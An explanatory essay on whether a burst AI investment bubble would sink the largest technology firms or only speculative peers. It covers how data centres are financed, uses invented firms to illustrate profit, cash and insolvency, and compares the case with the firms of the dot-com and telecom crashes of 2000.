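# Would the bursting of an AI investment bubble sink the largest technology firms or only their speculative peers?

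## The companies building AI and where their money comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips and the equipment that cools and powers them. In the mid-2020s a few of the world's richest companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on these buildings. Many younger firms grew up around these companies, many of which depend on loans or on investors willing to wait for a return. Nobody knows yet whether people and businesses will pay enough for AI to cover the cost.

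In the week to 20 November 2026, the Nasdaq, a share index heavy with technology firms, fell 10%. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) described fears of a repeat of the dot-com bust of 2000, which wiped out internet companies that often had no profits. AI companies own shares in, lend to and buy from one another, so people ask which of them would survive a bust and whether one failure would bring down others.

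### The path of one dollar

When a business pays a dollar to have Claude write computer code, the dollar goes first to Anthropic, the lab that develops Claude. Businesses that pay by usage, as they do for electricity, supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus for its share sale, as reported by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

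Anthropic spends most of its revenue on computing power, which it rents from companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company), plus two smaller specialists, Nscale and Lambda. By Kahn's figures, about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue went on running the models for customers, and about 60 cents on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

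The landlord's rent mostly recovers the cost of things it has already bought. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, prices a representative AI campus at about $8.2 billion. Such a campus draws 200 megawatts, as much electricity over a year as some 170,000 American households. Computing equipment, chiefly racks of AI chips, accounts for $5.6 billion of the construction cost (about 68%), buildings for $2.2 billion (27%), and substations and grid connections for $0.4 billion (5%). Electricity is an additional running cost.

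Other estimates are similar. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), three economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, put the share at three quarters as a rule of thumb. By any of these estimates, most of the money buys equipment that will be out of date long before the buildings that house it.

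Somebody has to find the $8.2 billion before the campus earns any revenue, which may never come. A company with a large older business can cover much of that spending from its own income, while a young company has to borrow or sell shares.

### Who the firms are

Hyperscalers are the giant operators of data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. All four made their fortunes in online shopping, software or advertising. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out computing power over the internet, a business known as cloud computing, and all four use a lot of it themselves. Meta, for instance, runs an AI agent called Muse. Published totals for the hyperscalers differ partly because some also include Oracle, an older software company that has moved into cloud computing, or SpaceX.

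Money spent on AI data centres eventually reaches the chip suppliers. Nvidia designs the chips that do much of the world's AI work, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and Broadcom helps large customers design their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted all three among the companies worth more than a trillion dollars. These suppliers collect their money when a data centre is built rather than when it is used, so their sales can look strong before the buyers know whether they bought too much.

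Independent AI labs develop leading AI models without belonging to a larger firm. The most important are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Google's Gemini models compete with theirs, but Google's parent, Alphabet, can cover losses on Gemini for as long as its advertising business makes enough money. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent. In March 2026 neither had a public credit rating, and an earlier draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper argues that neither could have supported large-scale infrastructure financing alone. Because the labs get their computing through hyperscalers, they in effect rely on the hyperscalers' standing with lenders as well as their machines.

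Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips in data centres. The best known is CoreWeave, and others include Nscale and Lambda. They provide a service similar to that of Amazon's cloud division, but have no retail business like Amazon's. Property developers and real estate investment trusts (companies that own buildings and earn their income from rent) build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers or other large tenants.

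Lenders and shareholders finance all of these companies. The lenders include banks and specialist funds. *AI数据中心债务隐藏术* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu, names Blue Owl, PIMCO and Blackstone among the financiers of data centres and traces part of their money to insurance annuities and pensions. Shareholders range from founders to people who have never chosen to invest in an AI company. As NPR points out, AI-related shares make up a substantial part of the main American index, the S&P 500, so index funds, pensions and ordinary retirement accounts hold them.

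The groups overlap. Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic and CoreWeave, which both use its chips. This is called circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer.

### Profit and cash

A company can make a profit and run out of money in the same year, because accountants measure profit and cash flow differently. Much of the dispute over which companies would survive a bust depends on this difference.

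A hypothetical small data-centre company has revenue, the total it earns from customers, of $100 million. It spends $50 million on wages, electricity and other running costs. In its first year it also spends $80 million on long-lived assets, which is called capital expenditure. Of this, $60 million goes on chips that it expects to use for six years and $20 million on a building that it expects to use for twenty. In its second year it buys no long-lived assets. The table leaves out tax and interest, and assumes that the company and its customers pay every bill on time.

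| In millions of dollars | Year 1: building | Year 2: no building |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Running costs | −50 | −50 |
| Depreciation | −20 | −31 |
| Profit | 30 | 19 |
| Depreciation added back | +20 | +31 |
| Operating cash flow | 50 | 50 |
| Capital expenditure | −80 | 0 |
| Free cash flow | −30 | 50 |

Accountants spread the price of a chip over the years it is used, rather than charging it all against profit on the day of purchase. The SEC, the American market regulator, explains this practice, called depreciation, in its *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007). The company starts with $20 million a year of depreciation on older equipment. From the second year, the new chips add $10 million a year and the new building adds $1 million.

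Recording depreciation takes no cash out of the company, so it is added back when calculating operating cash flow, the cash that everyday business brings in. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. In the first year the company reports a $30 million profit but still has to find $30 million in cash. In the second year profit falls by more than a third, yet the company brings in plenty of cash. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warns in *Using Financial Statements to Evaluate Investment Opportunities* that even a profitable company can get into trouble if it does not generate enough cash to pay its bills.

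Profit also depends on an estimate of how long the chips will last. Assuming three years instead of six doubles their depreciation to $20 million a year and cuts second-year profit from $19 million to $9 million, with no change in that year's cash. Six years is a realistic assumption, since Alphabet assigns roughly that life to its own servers.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald. The four hyperscalers have told investors to expect capital expenditure of about $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. That is nearly three times the 2024 level, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Not all of it is for AI, or even for data centres. Amazon says only that most of its share will go to its cloud business. Larger totals usually include more firms. *Wall Street wipes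 $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of up to $828 billion, which includes SpaceX.

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five firms, including Oracle, will spend more than $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. He expects this spending to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

### Bonds, leases, private credit and shares

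A firm with negative free cash flow can draw on its savings for a while. After that it has to raise money from outside, and the type of funding it chooses determines what it will owe if the AI income doesn't arrive.

The invented company could sell $30 million of bonds, which are loans cut into pieces that investors can trade. At 5% interest for ten years, it would pay $1.5 million a year and then return the $30 million, whatever happened to AI. Hyperscalers borrow cheaply this way because they have investment-grade credit ratings, meaning that rating agencies consider them unlikely to default. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

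The company could instead have a developer put up the building and then lease it, agreeing to pay rent for a fixed number of years. This would cut first-year capital expenditure from $80 million to $60 million and the cash shortfall from $30 million to $10 million. The rent would then come out of operating cash flow each year.

Hyperscalers use a more elaborate arrangement. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common pattern in which investors set up a separate company to own the data centre. That company borrows most of what it needs from private lenders, while the hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may add guarantees. Meta has similar arrangements in Louisiana and Texas. Fitzgerald reports that it owns 20% of two projects with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029.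 Until a lease begins, the promised rent is an off-balance-sheet commitment, which means the accounts do not yet record it as debt. The developer's lenders still rely on that rent, and few of them would lend on those terms without a tenant like Meta.

Such lenders often supply private credit. A fund negotiates a loan directly with the borrower and usually holds it until it is repaid, whereas bonds are traded in the market. The borrower gets money quickly, on terms that fit its project, and can renegotiate with the lender if construction runs late. Investors in these funds typically cannot withdraw their money for four to eight years, so a fund is less exposed than a bank to many people withdrawing at once. However, outsiders can see little of what the funds are doing. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that private credit funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies total more than $200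 billion, up from near zero about a decade earlier.

Van Nieuwerburgh cites a 2025 Morgan Stanley projection that private credit would supply about $800 billion of the debt behind hyperscalers' computing needs for 2025 to 2028, and ordinary corporate debt only about $200 billion. The Bank of England's estimate of bond sales for 2026 alone is already one and a half times that $200 billion. The biggest firms have done far more of the borrowing in their own names than Morgan Stanley projected.

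Selling shares is the funding method that burdens a company least if it gets into trouble, because shareholders own part of the firm and have no right to repayment. If the invented company sold $30 million of new shares and AI income then collapsed, it would owe the buyers nothing. Existing owners dislike this method because each new share reduces their stake, and it works well only while share prices are high. Those prices currently depend on what the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) calls "very ambitious earnings expectations".

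A company whose share price falls keeps its cash, but it must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. That can be an emergency for a firm that needs new investors every year, while a firm that funds itself from its operations can wait for the price to recover.

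## What a burst bubble is, and what it means for a firm to sink

A bubble is a period in which people pay more for assets, or spend more on building things, than later income can justify. An investor who pays $400 for a share that earns $10 a year gets a return of 2.5% in earnings, about half what the American government was paying on ten-year loans in November 2026. The investor accepts so little because earnings might grow. Nobody can tell on the day of the purchase whether earnings will reach $40 a share, which would make $400 a good price, or stay at $10, which would mean the investor bought in a bubble.

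Overbuilding can happen alongside overpriced shares. EconoFact, a site where economists explain public questions, gives the example of 19th-century American railways, which borrowed heavily to build new lines until they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy. Many railways went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, and the financial panic of 1873 followed.

The same could happen to the $8.2 billion AI campus that Van Nieuwerburgh priced. If its computing equipment lasts six years and its buildings and grid connections last twenty, the owner has to recover about $1.06 billion a year on top of running costs before lenders or shareholders see any return. If customers will pay only $800 million a year above running costs, the campus never earns back its price. The owner will still keep it open, because $800 million is better than nothing, and the extra capacity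 will push down the rent that all other owners can charge, including those that built sensibly.

Economists disagree about whether anyone can recognise a bubble before it bursts. Eugene Fama has long argued that the word means little unless somebody can reliably predict when prices will fall, and he doubts that anybody can. Robert Shiller compares share prices with the average of the previous ten years' earnings, and finds that poor returns have tended to follow very high ratios. Even if Shiller is right, the ratio is a poor guide to when prices will fall. Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, warned of "irrational exuberance" in 1996, but the crash did not come until 2000. Fortune (2025) recounts that the Nasdaq more than tripled in the last year and a half before the peak.

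Central bankers usually avoid saying whether asset prices are in a bubble. Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed until 2026, told reporters on 29 October 2025 that "we don't look at any one asset price and say, hey, that is wrong", according to a rough transcript by MNI (2025), a financial news service. At the same press conference, with 25 years of hindsight, he said the dot-com era had been a clear bubble.

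The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, a major investor in AI, told Streitfeld in *Why the AI boom is different to the dot-com boom* that widespread talk of a bubble is the clearest sign that there isn't one, because bubbles need everybody to believe that prices cannot fall. Greenspan's early warning counts against this rule. A bubble can exist despite public worry, though the worry may be a sign that it has yet to peak.

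### Three ways to burst

A bubble can burst because share prices fall, because lenders withdraw, or because customers buy less than the builders expected. Each can happen without the others, and each hurts different firms.

Investors often value a company by its price-to-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by a year's earnings per share. At a ratio of 40, a company that earns $10 a share has a share price of $400. If investors become gloomier, or can get a better return elsewhere, they may pay only 15 times earnings, or $150. The price has then fallen 62.5%, although the company earns the same amount. At the lower ratio, earnings would have to rise to about $26.70 a share to bring the price back to $400, which would take about seven years at 15% growth a year.

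Share prices can fall without customers leaving. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, notes that Nvidia reported revenue more than double the previous year's in the same November week that the Nasdaq fell 10%.

When lenders withdraw, a firm can get into trouble even if its customers are still paying. Many borrowers plan to repay an old loan with a new one, or to finish a half-built data centre with money they haven't yet raised. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. A firm with plenty of savings can get through a few months of reduced lending, but one with a loan due in October may not.

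Disappointing demand does the most lasting damage because it takes away the income that was supposed to repay lenders and reward shareholders. It can also set off the other two. In *The AI Industry Is Losing*, the technology critic Ed Zitron quotes the BIS's 2026 annual report, which warns that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing". The BIS adds that if hyperscalers then cut their spending, many of their suppliers would struggle to replace the lost revenue and keep paying their own debts.

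In *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that advises banks, describes two scenarios. In one, share prices fall much as they did after 2000, which would wipe out about $33 trillion at early 2026 valuations, more than a year's output of the American economy. In the other, a wave of defaults on AI loans makes the fall worse, and lenders discover risks they didn't know they held, as banks did with American housing in 2008. Oliver Wyman also allows for a milder outcome, partly because the richest technology firms can borrow more in their own names and back some of the debt.

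*It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a similar list of causes in September 2025. He said that earlier building booms had ended because companies took on too much debt, the wider economy weakened, or demand fell. He thought a collapse in AI was "definitely a possibility".

### Four fates for a firm

People may mean different things when they ask whether a bust would "sink" Microsoft. A shareholder who loses 60% of her savings may feel that the company has sunk, while a bondholder who gets every payment on time will not.

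The table shows four invented firms just after a bust. All the figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Advertising firm | Data-centre landlord | Chip-rental firm | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What its assets would fetch | 120 | 12 | 4.5 | 90 |
| What it owes | 20 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Cash on hand or coming in this year | 30 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Payments due this year | 6 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4 |
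| Fate | Shares collapse, but it pays its bills | Liquidity shortfall | Insolvency | Survives, but loses its lead |

The advertising firm has a billion shares and earns $10 on each. When its price-to-earnings ratio drops from 40 to 15, its market value falls from $400 billion to $150 billion. Its lenders are safe because it has five times the cash it needs this year, but the fall hurts its owners and any employees who take part of their pay in shares.

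If this happened to enough large firms at once, it would affect the whole economy. Zitron (2026), in *AI Had Better Work Out*, calculates that nine companies, including Nvidia, the four hyperscalers and CoreWeave, made up about 46.5% of the Nasdaq 100 index in October 2026. He also cites Fed data showing that shares accounted for 37.9% of American household wealth in the second quarter of 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was talking about an economy that relies on that wealth when he said "we're going to have a problem" if AI doesn't work out. He could be right even if none of the largest firms defaults.

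The data-centre landlord owns more than it owes, but it has a liquidity shortfall. A $4 billion bond and $500 million of interest fall due this year, and the firm had planned to repay the bond by selling a new one, which nobody will now buy. The landlord can try to sell a building, but other landlords may be selling too. If rushed sales cut the value of its assets from $12 billion to less than $9 billion, the landlord becomes insolvent. A loan from a rich parent company or a patient bank could prevent that.

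The chip-rental firm has the opposite problem. It bought $10 billion of chips, using $8 billion of debt. After demand fell, the chips would fetch only $4 billion, and the firm has $500 million in cash. It is therefore insolvent, but it can easily pay this year's interest of $600 million because its customers still bring in $1 billion a year after running costs. If its loan falls due in four years, it may carry on until then, but it will have saved only about $2 billion towards the $8 billion debt, and its ageing chips will probably fetch even less than they would now.

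If a firm went bankrupt, its machines could keep running. Its lenders could take them over and sell them cheaply to a buyer who could make money at the lower price. Zuckerberg has said that companies went under in earlier booms but left valuable assets behind.

The software firm never comes close to missing a payment, but its share of the world's accounting software market falls from half to a fifth in ten years. It spent $60 billion on data centres that turned out to be worth $20 billion, and wrote off the other $40 billion. While it neglected its old products, a rival won over its customers. Zuckerberg worries that Meta could lose its position for the opposite reason. He said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk, because Meta could end up "out of position" on the most important technology.

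Here, a firm sinks if it becomes insolvent or has a liquidity shortfall it can't bridge. A collapsed share price and a lost lead over competitors harm a company but leave it able to pay what it owes. They are also weak predictors of its long-term future. Cisco's and Amazon's share prices both collapsed after 2000, but the two companies fared very differently afterwards.

### The survival argument

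The survival argument says that a burst AI bubble would ruin speculative peers but leave the largest technology firms standing. A speculative peer is a firm that can meet its obligations only if AI income grows as hoped or investors keep supplying money. Few people set the argument out in full, but it needs something like these five premises:

1. The giants earn most of their profit outside AI.
2. They can fund their AI spending themselves.
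3. If AI disappoints, they can cut the spending and absorb the losses on what they have already built.
4. The failure of their partners would not drag them down.
5. Firms of this kind survived the last comparable bust.

Premise 1, which people tend to rely on, isn't enough by itself. A company can earn $100 billion a year from advertising and still sink if it has committed to spending $150 billion a year on data centres. Premise 3 covers whether it can get out of those commitments.

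Premise 2 matters less than it seems to. A giant that can't cover its AI spending from its own income could still survive by spending less, if it cuts soon enough and its contracts allow it. A giant that paid for everything out of income may still have backed other firms' debts, for instance by guaranteeing a developer's loan. Premise 4 could then fail, and the giant would take losses that don't appear in its own spending plans.

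Premise 5 is evidence that the first four hold often enough in practice. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely today's largest firms resemble those that survived the last bubble.

The argument also predicts that the speculative peers would sink, and that prediction could be wrong even if all five premises are true. An independent AI lab might win enough customers to cover its costs, or one of the largest firms might decide that rescuing the lab costs less than losing it as a customer.

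### Who holds it and who denies it

David Streitfeld argued in The New York Times in December 2025 that companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta, which finance and control AI, are "in no danger of going kaput", unlike the dot-com start-ups. He pointed out that Amazon sells as much toothpaste as ever while it spends billions on data centres, and that Google sells as many ads as ever. These examples illustrate premise 1. Streitfeld doesn't discuss what the same companies have promised to pay in future years.

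He quotes Powell in support, but Powell had claimed less. At the October 2025 press conference, a Politico reporter asked how worried he was about what a sudden contraction in technology investment would do to the economy. Powell replied that today's highly valued companies "actually have earnings", whereas the dot-coms had been "ideas rather than companies". He was explaining why he thought this boom was different, and he didn't say what would happen to anyone if it ended badly. According to *Powell says that, unlike the dotcom boom, AI spending isn't a bubble* (Roytburg, 2025), he also said, "I don't know how those investments will work out."

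Powell's remarks are also dated. Roytburg took him to mean that companies were financing AI mainly from their own cash flow rather than speculative debt. That is premise 2, and it was easier to believe in 2025, before free cash flow turned negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Powell's successor at the Fed, Kevin Warsh, has been less reassuring. On 16 November 2026 he outlined three possible futures for AI, and in one of them the boom itself becomes the threat (Duprey, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Outlined 3 Possible Futures for AI Yesterday*).

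"We're not at risk of going out of business," Zuckerberg said of Meta in September 2025, Windows Central reports. He saw an "open question" about how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep raising money, which depended partly on economic conditions outside their control. He has an interest in saying so, since he competes with both labs and wants shareholders to accept his spending. Deutsche Bank, which had less at stake, judged that month that the leading technology companies had healthier balance sheets and sturdier businesses than the dot-com favourites, Fortune reports.

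Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, disputes the companies' reported earnings. Fortune (2025) reports his estimate that big technology companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating reported profits by 20.8% at Meta and 26.9% at Oracle. If he is right, Meta's true profit would be about 17% lower than reported. That would be a good reason to pay less for the shares, but Meta would still keep most of its reported profit. Since depreciation isn't a cash cost, the understatement would threaten Meta's ability to pay its bills only if the chips wear out early and Meta has to keep buying replacements.

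Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, said in BBC News' *Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'*, from November 2025, that no company would be immune if the bubble burst, "including us". He was answering a question about whether Google would escape the effects, and he also said that it could weather the storm. He thought Google was better placed than others because it owns everything from the chips to the AI models. His warning is therefore weaker evidence against the survival argument than the headlines suggested. Alphabet was worth $3.5 trillion at the time. A fall of 62.5% would have wiped out about $2.2 trillion of its market value, but the company could still have paid every supplier.

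Zitron is much more hostile to AI than Pichai, yet even he doesn't expect all the giants to fail. In a January 2026 podcast, *AI Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble* (Zitron, 2026), he predicted write-downs of many billions of dollars at Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. He raised the possibility of bankruptcy only for Oracle, which had borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI. He also said he couldn't see anything surviving the collapse of CoreWeave, which is hard to reconcile with predicting only write-downs at Microsoft. In May he again distinguished between the firms, writing in *What If...We're In An AI Bubble?* that the collapse of OpenAI would leave Oracle "destitute" but Microsoft and Amazon only "short-changed".

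Part of the disagreement is about which companies count as the largest technology firms. Streitfeld's examples don't include Oracle, while some published totals for hyperscalers do. If Oracle counts, Zitron disagrees with the argument that the largest firms would survive, but his predictions for January and May mostly agree with it if the term covers only Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

His more recent objection also applies to those four. In *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, published on 1 December, Zitron (2026) describes some $4 trillion of future commitments at the hyperscalers, their suppliers and the two main labs as "time-bombs". He writes that nobody knows whether the damage from each would stay with the company that carries it. This challenges premises 3 and 4, and it is harder to answer than his remarks about worthless software because much of the $4 trillion comes from the Fed's own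 report on financial stability. He argues that outsiders can't rule out a loss large enough to exhaust one of the four hyperscalers, though he doesn't calculate one, because the companies mostly haven't disclosed when the payments fall due or which they could cancel.

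## Which firms survived the dot-com and telecom crashes

The survival argument's fifth premise is that firms like today's giants survived the last comparable bust. Two booms ended in 2000, one in internet companies and one in the telephone and data networks that carried their traffic. Microsoft, Intel and Amazon survived. WorldCom, a telephone company with more than ten times Amazon's revenue, went bankrupt, and Lucent, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, nearly did.

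### How companies paid for the two booms

Dot-com founders raised most of their money by selling shares. A venture capital fund would buy a stake in a young company, the company would sell shares to the public within a few years, and investors would put the proceeds into more start-ups. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, call the usual strategy "Get Big Fast", which meant spending heavily to take over a market before rivals arrived and leaving profit for later. Fund managers saw others backing this strategy and took that as a sign that it worked, although it was too early to know.

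Few internet firms profited from the 1999 Christmas shopping season. The Federal Reserve was also raising interest rates, which reached 6.5% in May 2000 (Smith, 2025, *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*). The Nasdaq fell 77% between March 2000 and September 2002, and funding for start-ups fell further. Goldfarb and colleagues report that new commitments to internet-related venture funds dropped from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

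Telecom companies relied much more on borrowing. A 1996 law had opened America's local telephone markets to newcomers, and engineers were learning to send far more data down each optical fibre. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a study for the Richmond Fed, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) trace the boom to such changes in regulation and technology. They date its start to 1997 and the bust to 2000. In their account, the changes made the market very hard to forecast, and the forecasts proved highly inaccurate.

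The best-known bad forecast came from WorldCom, which claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days when it was doubling about once a year. A builder who believed WorldCom would have planned for traffic to grow about 2,000-fold in three years instead of eightfold. Smith writes that companies laid more than 80 million miles of fibre across the United States, and that 85% to 95% of it was still unused four years after the bust.

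By then the industry had run up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, according to the Columbia University economist Noam (2006). Network companies halved their capital expenditure to save cash, so their suppliers lost much of their income. Telecom shares lost $4 trillion in value. The damage spread well beyond telecoms. American businesses' investment in computers, communications equipment and software grew by 24% a year after inflation between 1995 and 2000, then shrank by nearly 11% in 2001.

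### What happened to twelve firms

The table compares twelve well-known companies. Each share price fall is from the company's peak in 1999 or 2000 to its lowest point by the end of 2002. All figures are approximate.

| Firm | Share fall | Debt | Income from outside the boom | Fate | Years to regain old share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 65% | Almost none | Windows and Office software | Stayed profitable | 17 |
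| Intel | 80% | Little | Chips for personal computers | Stayed profitable | 26 |
| Oracle | 80% | Little | Database software | Stayed profitable | 14 |
| Cisco | 90% | None | Office networks | One year of losses | 26 |
| Amazon | 95% | $2 billion | Little | First full-year profit in 2003 | 10 |
| AOL Time Warner | 90% | $26 billion | Films, magazines, cable television | Survived a $99 billion loss | Never |
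| Lucent | 99% | Junk-rated by 2001 | Little | Nearly bankrupt; merged in 2006 | Never |
| Nortel | 99% | $4.5 billion | Little | Bankrupt in 2009 | Never |
| WorldCom | Over 99% | Over $30 billion | Long-distance calls | Bankrupt in 2002 | Never |
| Global Crossing | Over 99% | $12 billion | Little | Bankrupt in 2002 | Never |
| Webvan | Over 99% | Little | None | Closed in 2001 | Never |
| Pets.com | 99% | Little | None | Closed in 2000 | Never |

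Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company. It survived the crash, but its market value fell from more than $500 billion in March 2000 to about $60 billion in October 2002 (Estrada, 2026, *Critical infrastructure for the AI era*). Its share price did not set a new record until December 2025, when it reached $80.25 (Vlastelica and Reinicke, 2025, *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*). Consumer prices had nearly doubled by then, so shares bought at the peak were worth only about half as much in real terms, leaving dividends aside.

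Intel's shares passed their August 2000 high in April 2026, according to Barchart's *Intel Stock Proves That AI Is Bigger Than the Internet* (2026). Cisco and Intel owe much of their recovery to AI spending. If that spending is a bubble, their "years to regain" figures may need revising.

None of this endangered the lenders to Cisco and Intel, which resemble the invented advertising firm whose shares collapsed while it kept paying its bills. Microsoft was safer still, with about $24 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2000. It had also put billions into telephone and cable companies. The following year it wrote down its investments by $4.8 billion and still made a profit of more than $7 billion, because people kept buying Windows and Office.

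AOL Time Warner took a much larger loss, about $99 billion in 2002. The company was formed when AOL, an internet provider, used its highly valued shares to buy Time Warner, which owned film studios, magazines and cable networks. Nearly all of the loss came from write-downs, which took no cash out of the company, and subscribers went on paying for cable television. Shareholders lost about 90% from the peak, but the company kept up its debt payments.

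WorldCom also had a large older business, carrying long-distance calls for millions of customers. But competition was driving down the price of those calls while the company had to pay interest on more than $30 billion of debt. Its executives hid billions of dollars of running costs by recording them as capital expenditure, which made profit look higher. After the fraud came out in June 2002, lenders abandoned the company and it was bankrupt within a month.

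WorldCom's failure is a serious problem for a survival argument that rests on premise 1. The company earned most of its money outside the internet boom, as today's giants earn most of theirs outside AI, but that income was shrinking and its debts were too big. The fraud at WorldCom makes it an imperfect test, since an honest company might have cut back sooner. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, had already gone bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt and no comparable older business.

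### How Amazon's cash lasted

In 2000, Amazon looked much more like a speculative firm than a giant. It had never made a profit, and it owed about $2.1 billion by the end of that year. In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of cash within a year.

Suria was wrong, partly because Amazon had sold €690 million of bonds in February 2000, a few weeks before the Nasdaq peaked. It therefore began 2001 with about $1.1 billion in cash and securities. It then closed warehouses, cut 1,300 jobs and sharply reduced capital expenditure. Free cash flow rose from about −$170 million in 2001 to about $135 million in 2002. Most of Amazon's debt didn't fall due until 2008 or later, so the company had years to become profitable before it had to repay or refinance it.

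Without the February bonds, Amazon would have started 2001 with a little over $400 million, which might have been just enough to survive. But it collected money from shoppers before it paid its suppliers. If publishers had seen its cash run low and demanded payment up front, the $400 million could have disappeared quickly. A company with the same business and slightly worse timing could easily have failed.

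Webvan, an online grocer, took on costs that were harder to reverse. In 1999 it signed a contract worth about $1 billion for automated warehouses, before it knew whether its first one could make money. It closed in July 2001. strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* contrasts it with FreshDirect, another online grocer, which worked from a single site in Queens, New York, and delayed expanding until its methods were ready.

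Pets.com, which sold pet food and toys, spent $300 million in 268 days, by Smith's count. Pets.com and Webvan both needed to sell more shares to stay open, but by then investors had stopped buying.

### How many dot-coms survived

Pets.com has become the standard example of a dot-com, but it was more spectacular than most of them. An article on CIO Index describes its authors' informal poll, in which people usually guessed that around 90% of dot-coms had failed.

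Goldfarb and colleagues measured the failure rate for a group of start-ups chosen before anyone knew their fate. They began with 1,142 funding requests that one American venture capital fund received between 1998 and 2002. They kept the 788 companies that planned to earn revenue over the internet and had begun offering a product or service on a website. They used archived web pages and news reports to check whether each firm, or a company that had bought it, still offered the service in 2004.

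About 48% of the internet firms survived. Of those still operating at the end of 1999, an average of 14% closed each year. American carmakers disappeared at about the same rate in the first decade of the 1900s, and at 21% a year during the industry's shakeout in 1910 and 1911. The tyre industry lost 30% of its firms in 1921 alone. By those standards, internet firms did no worse than other young businesses.

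Firms with venture capital were not clearly more or less likely to close than firms without it. The study can't fully separate the effect of the money from the quality of the firms that attracted it. But if funds picked the better firms, as they try to, those firms should have lasted longer, and there is no clear sign that they did.

These results are less comforting for investors than the 48% suggests. The 138 firms in the sample each raised at least $3 million, and $2.92 billion altogether. Half of them had closed by the end of the study. Another 17 had been sold or had gone public at an average value of $72.6 million, or about $1.2 billion in total. Even if investors had received all of that, they would have recovered only about 42% of what they put in. The other 52 firms were still private and might have been worth something.

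The study is a weak guide to what would happen to OpenAI or CoreWeave. Most of the 788 firms had raised no money from outside investors, and those with venture capital had raised $23.5 million on average. A company that has signed long contracts for computing, or borrowed to buy chips, can't cut its costs to match its revenue nearly as easily as a website with five employees and no debt. The lenders and borrowers of the telecom boom are a better guide to what would happen to such a company.

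### How Lucent and Nortel lent to their own customers

During the boom, many new telephone companies wanted equipment but couldn't pay for it. Peterson writes in *Vendor finance* that some of the biggest and most reckless lenders of the period were equipment makers rather than banks. Nvidia's investments in its customers have revived interest in vendor financing.

Suppose a phone company orders $100 million of switches that cost Lucent $60 million to make, and Lucent lends it the $100 million to pay for them. Lucent can now report $100 million of revenue and a $40 million profit, although it has spent $60 million in cash and received no outside money. If Lucent then sells the loan to a bank, it gets its $100 million, but the bank may require Lucent to guarantee payment if the customer defaults. If nobody buys the loan and the phone company fails, Lucent loses its $60 million and never receives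 the $40 million it reported as profit.

Lucent's commitments to finance its customers more than doubled in its 1999 financial year and stood at $7.2 billion by March 2000, according to Lehman Brothers figures in CFO, a magazine for finance directors. They reached $8.1 billion that September, of which customers had drawn only $2.0 billion, according to Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K405* (2001), the company's annual report to regulators. Over the next year Lucent cut its total commitments to $5.3 billion, but the amount drawn rose to $3.0 billion just as customers began to fail.

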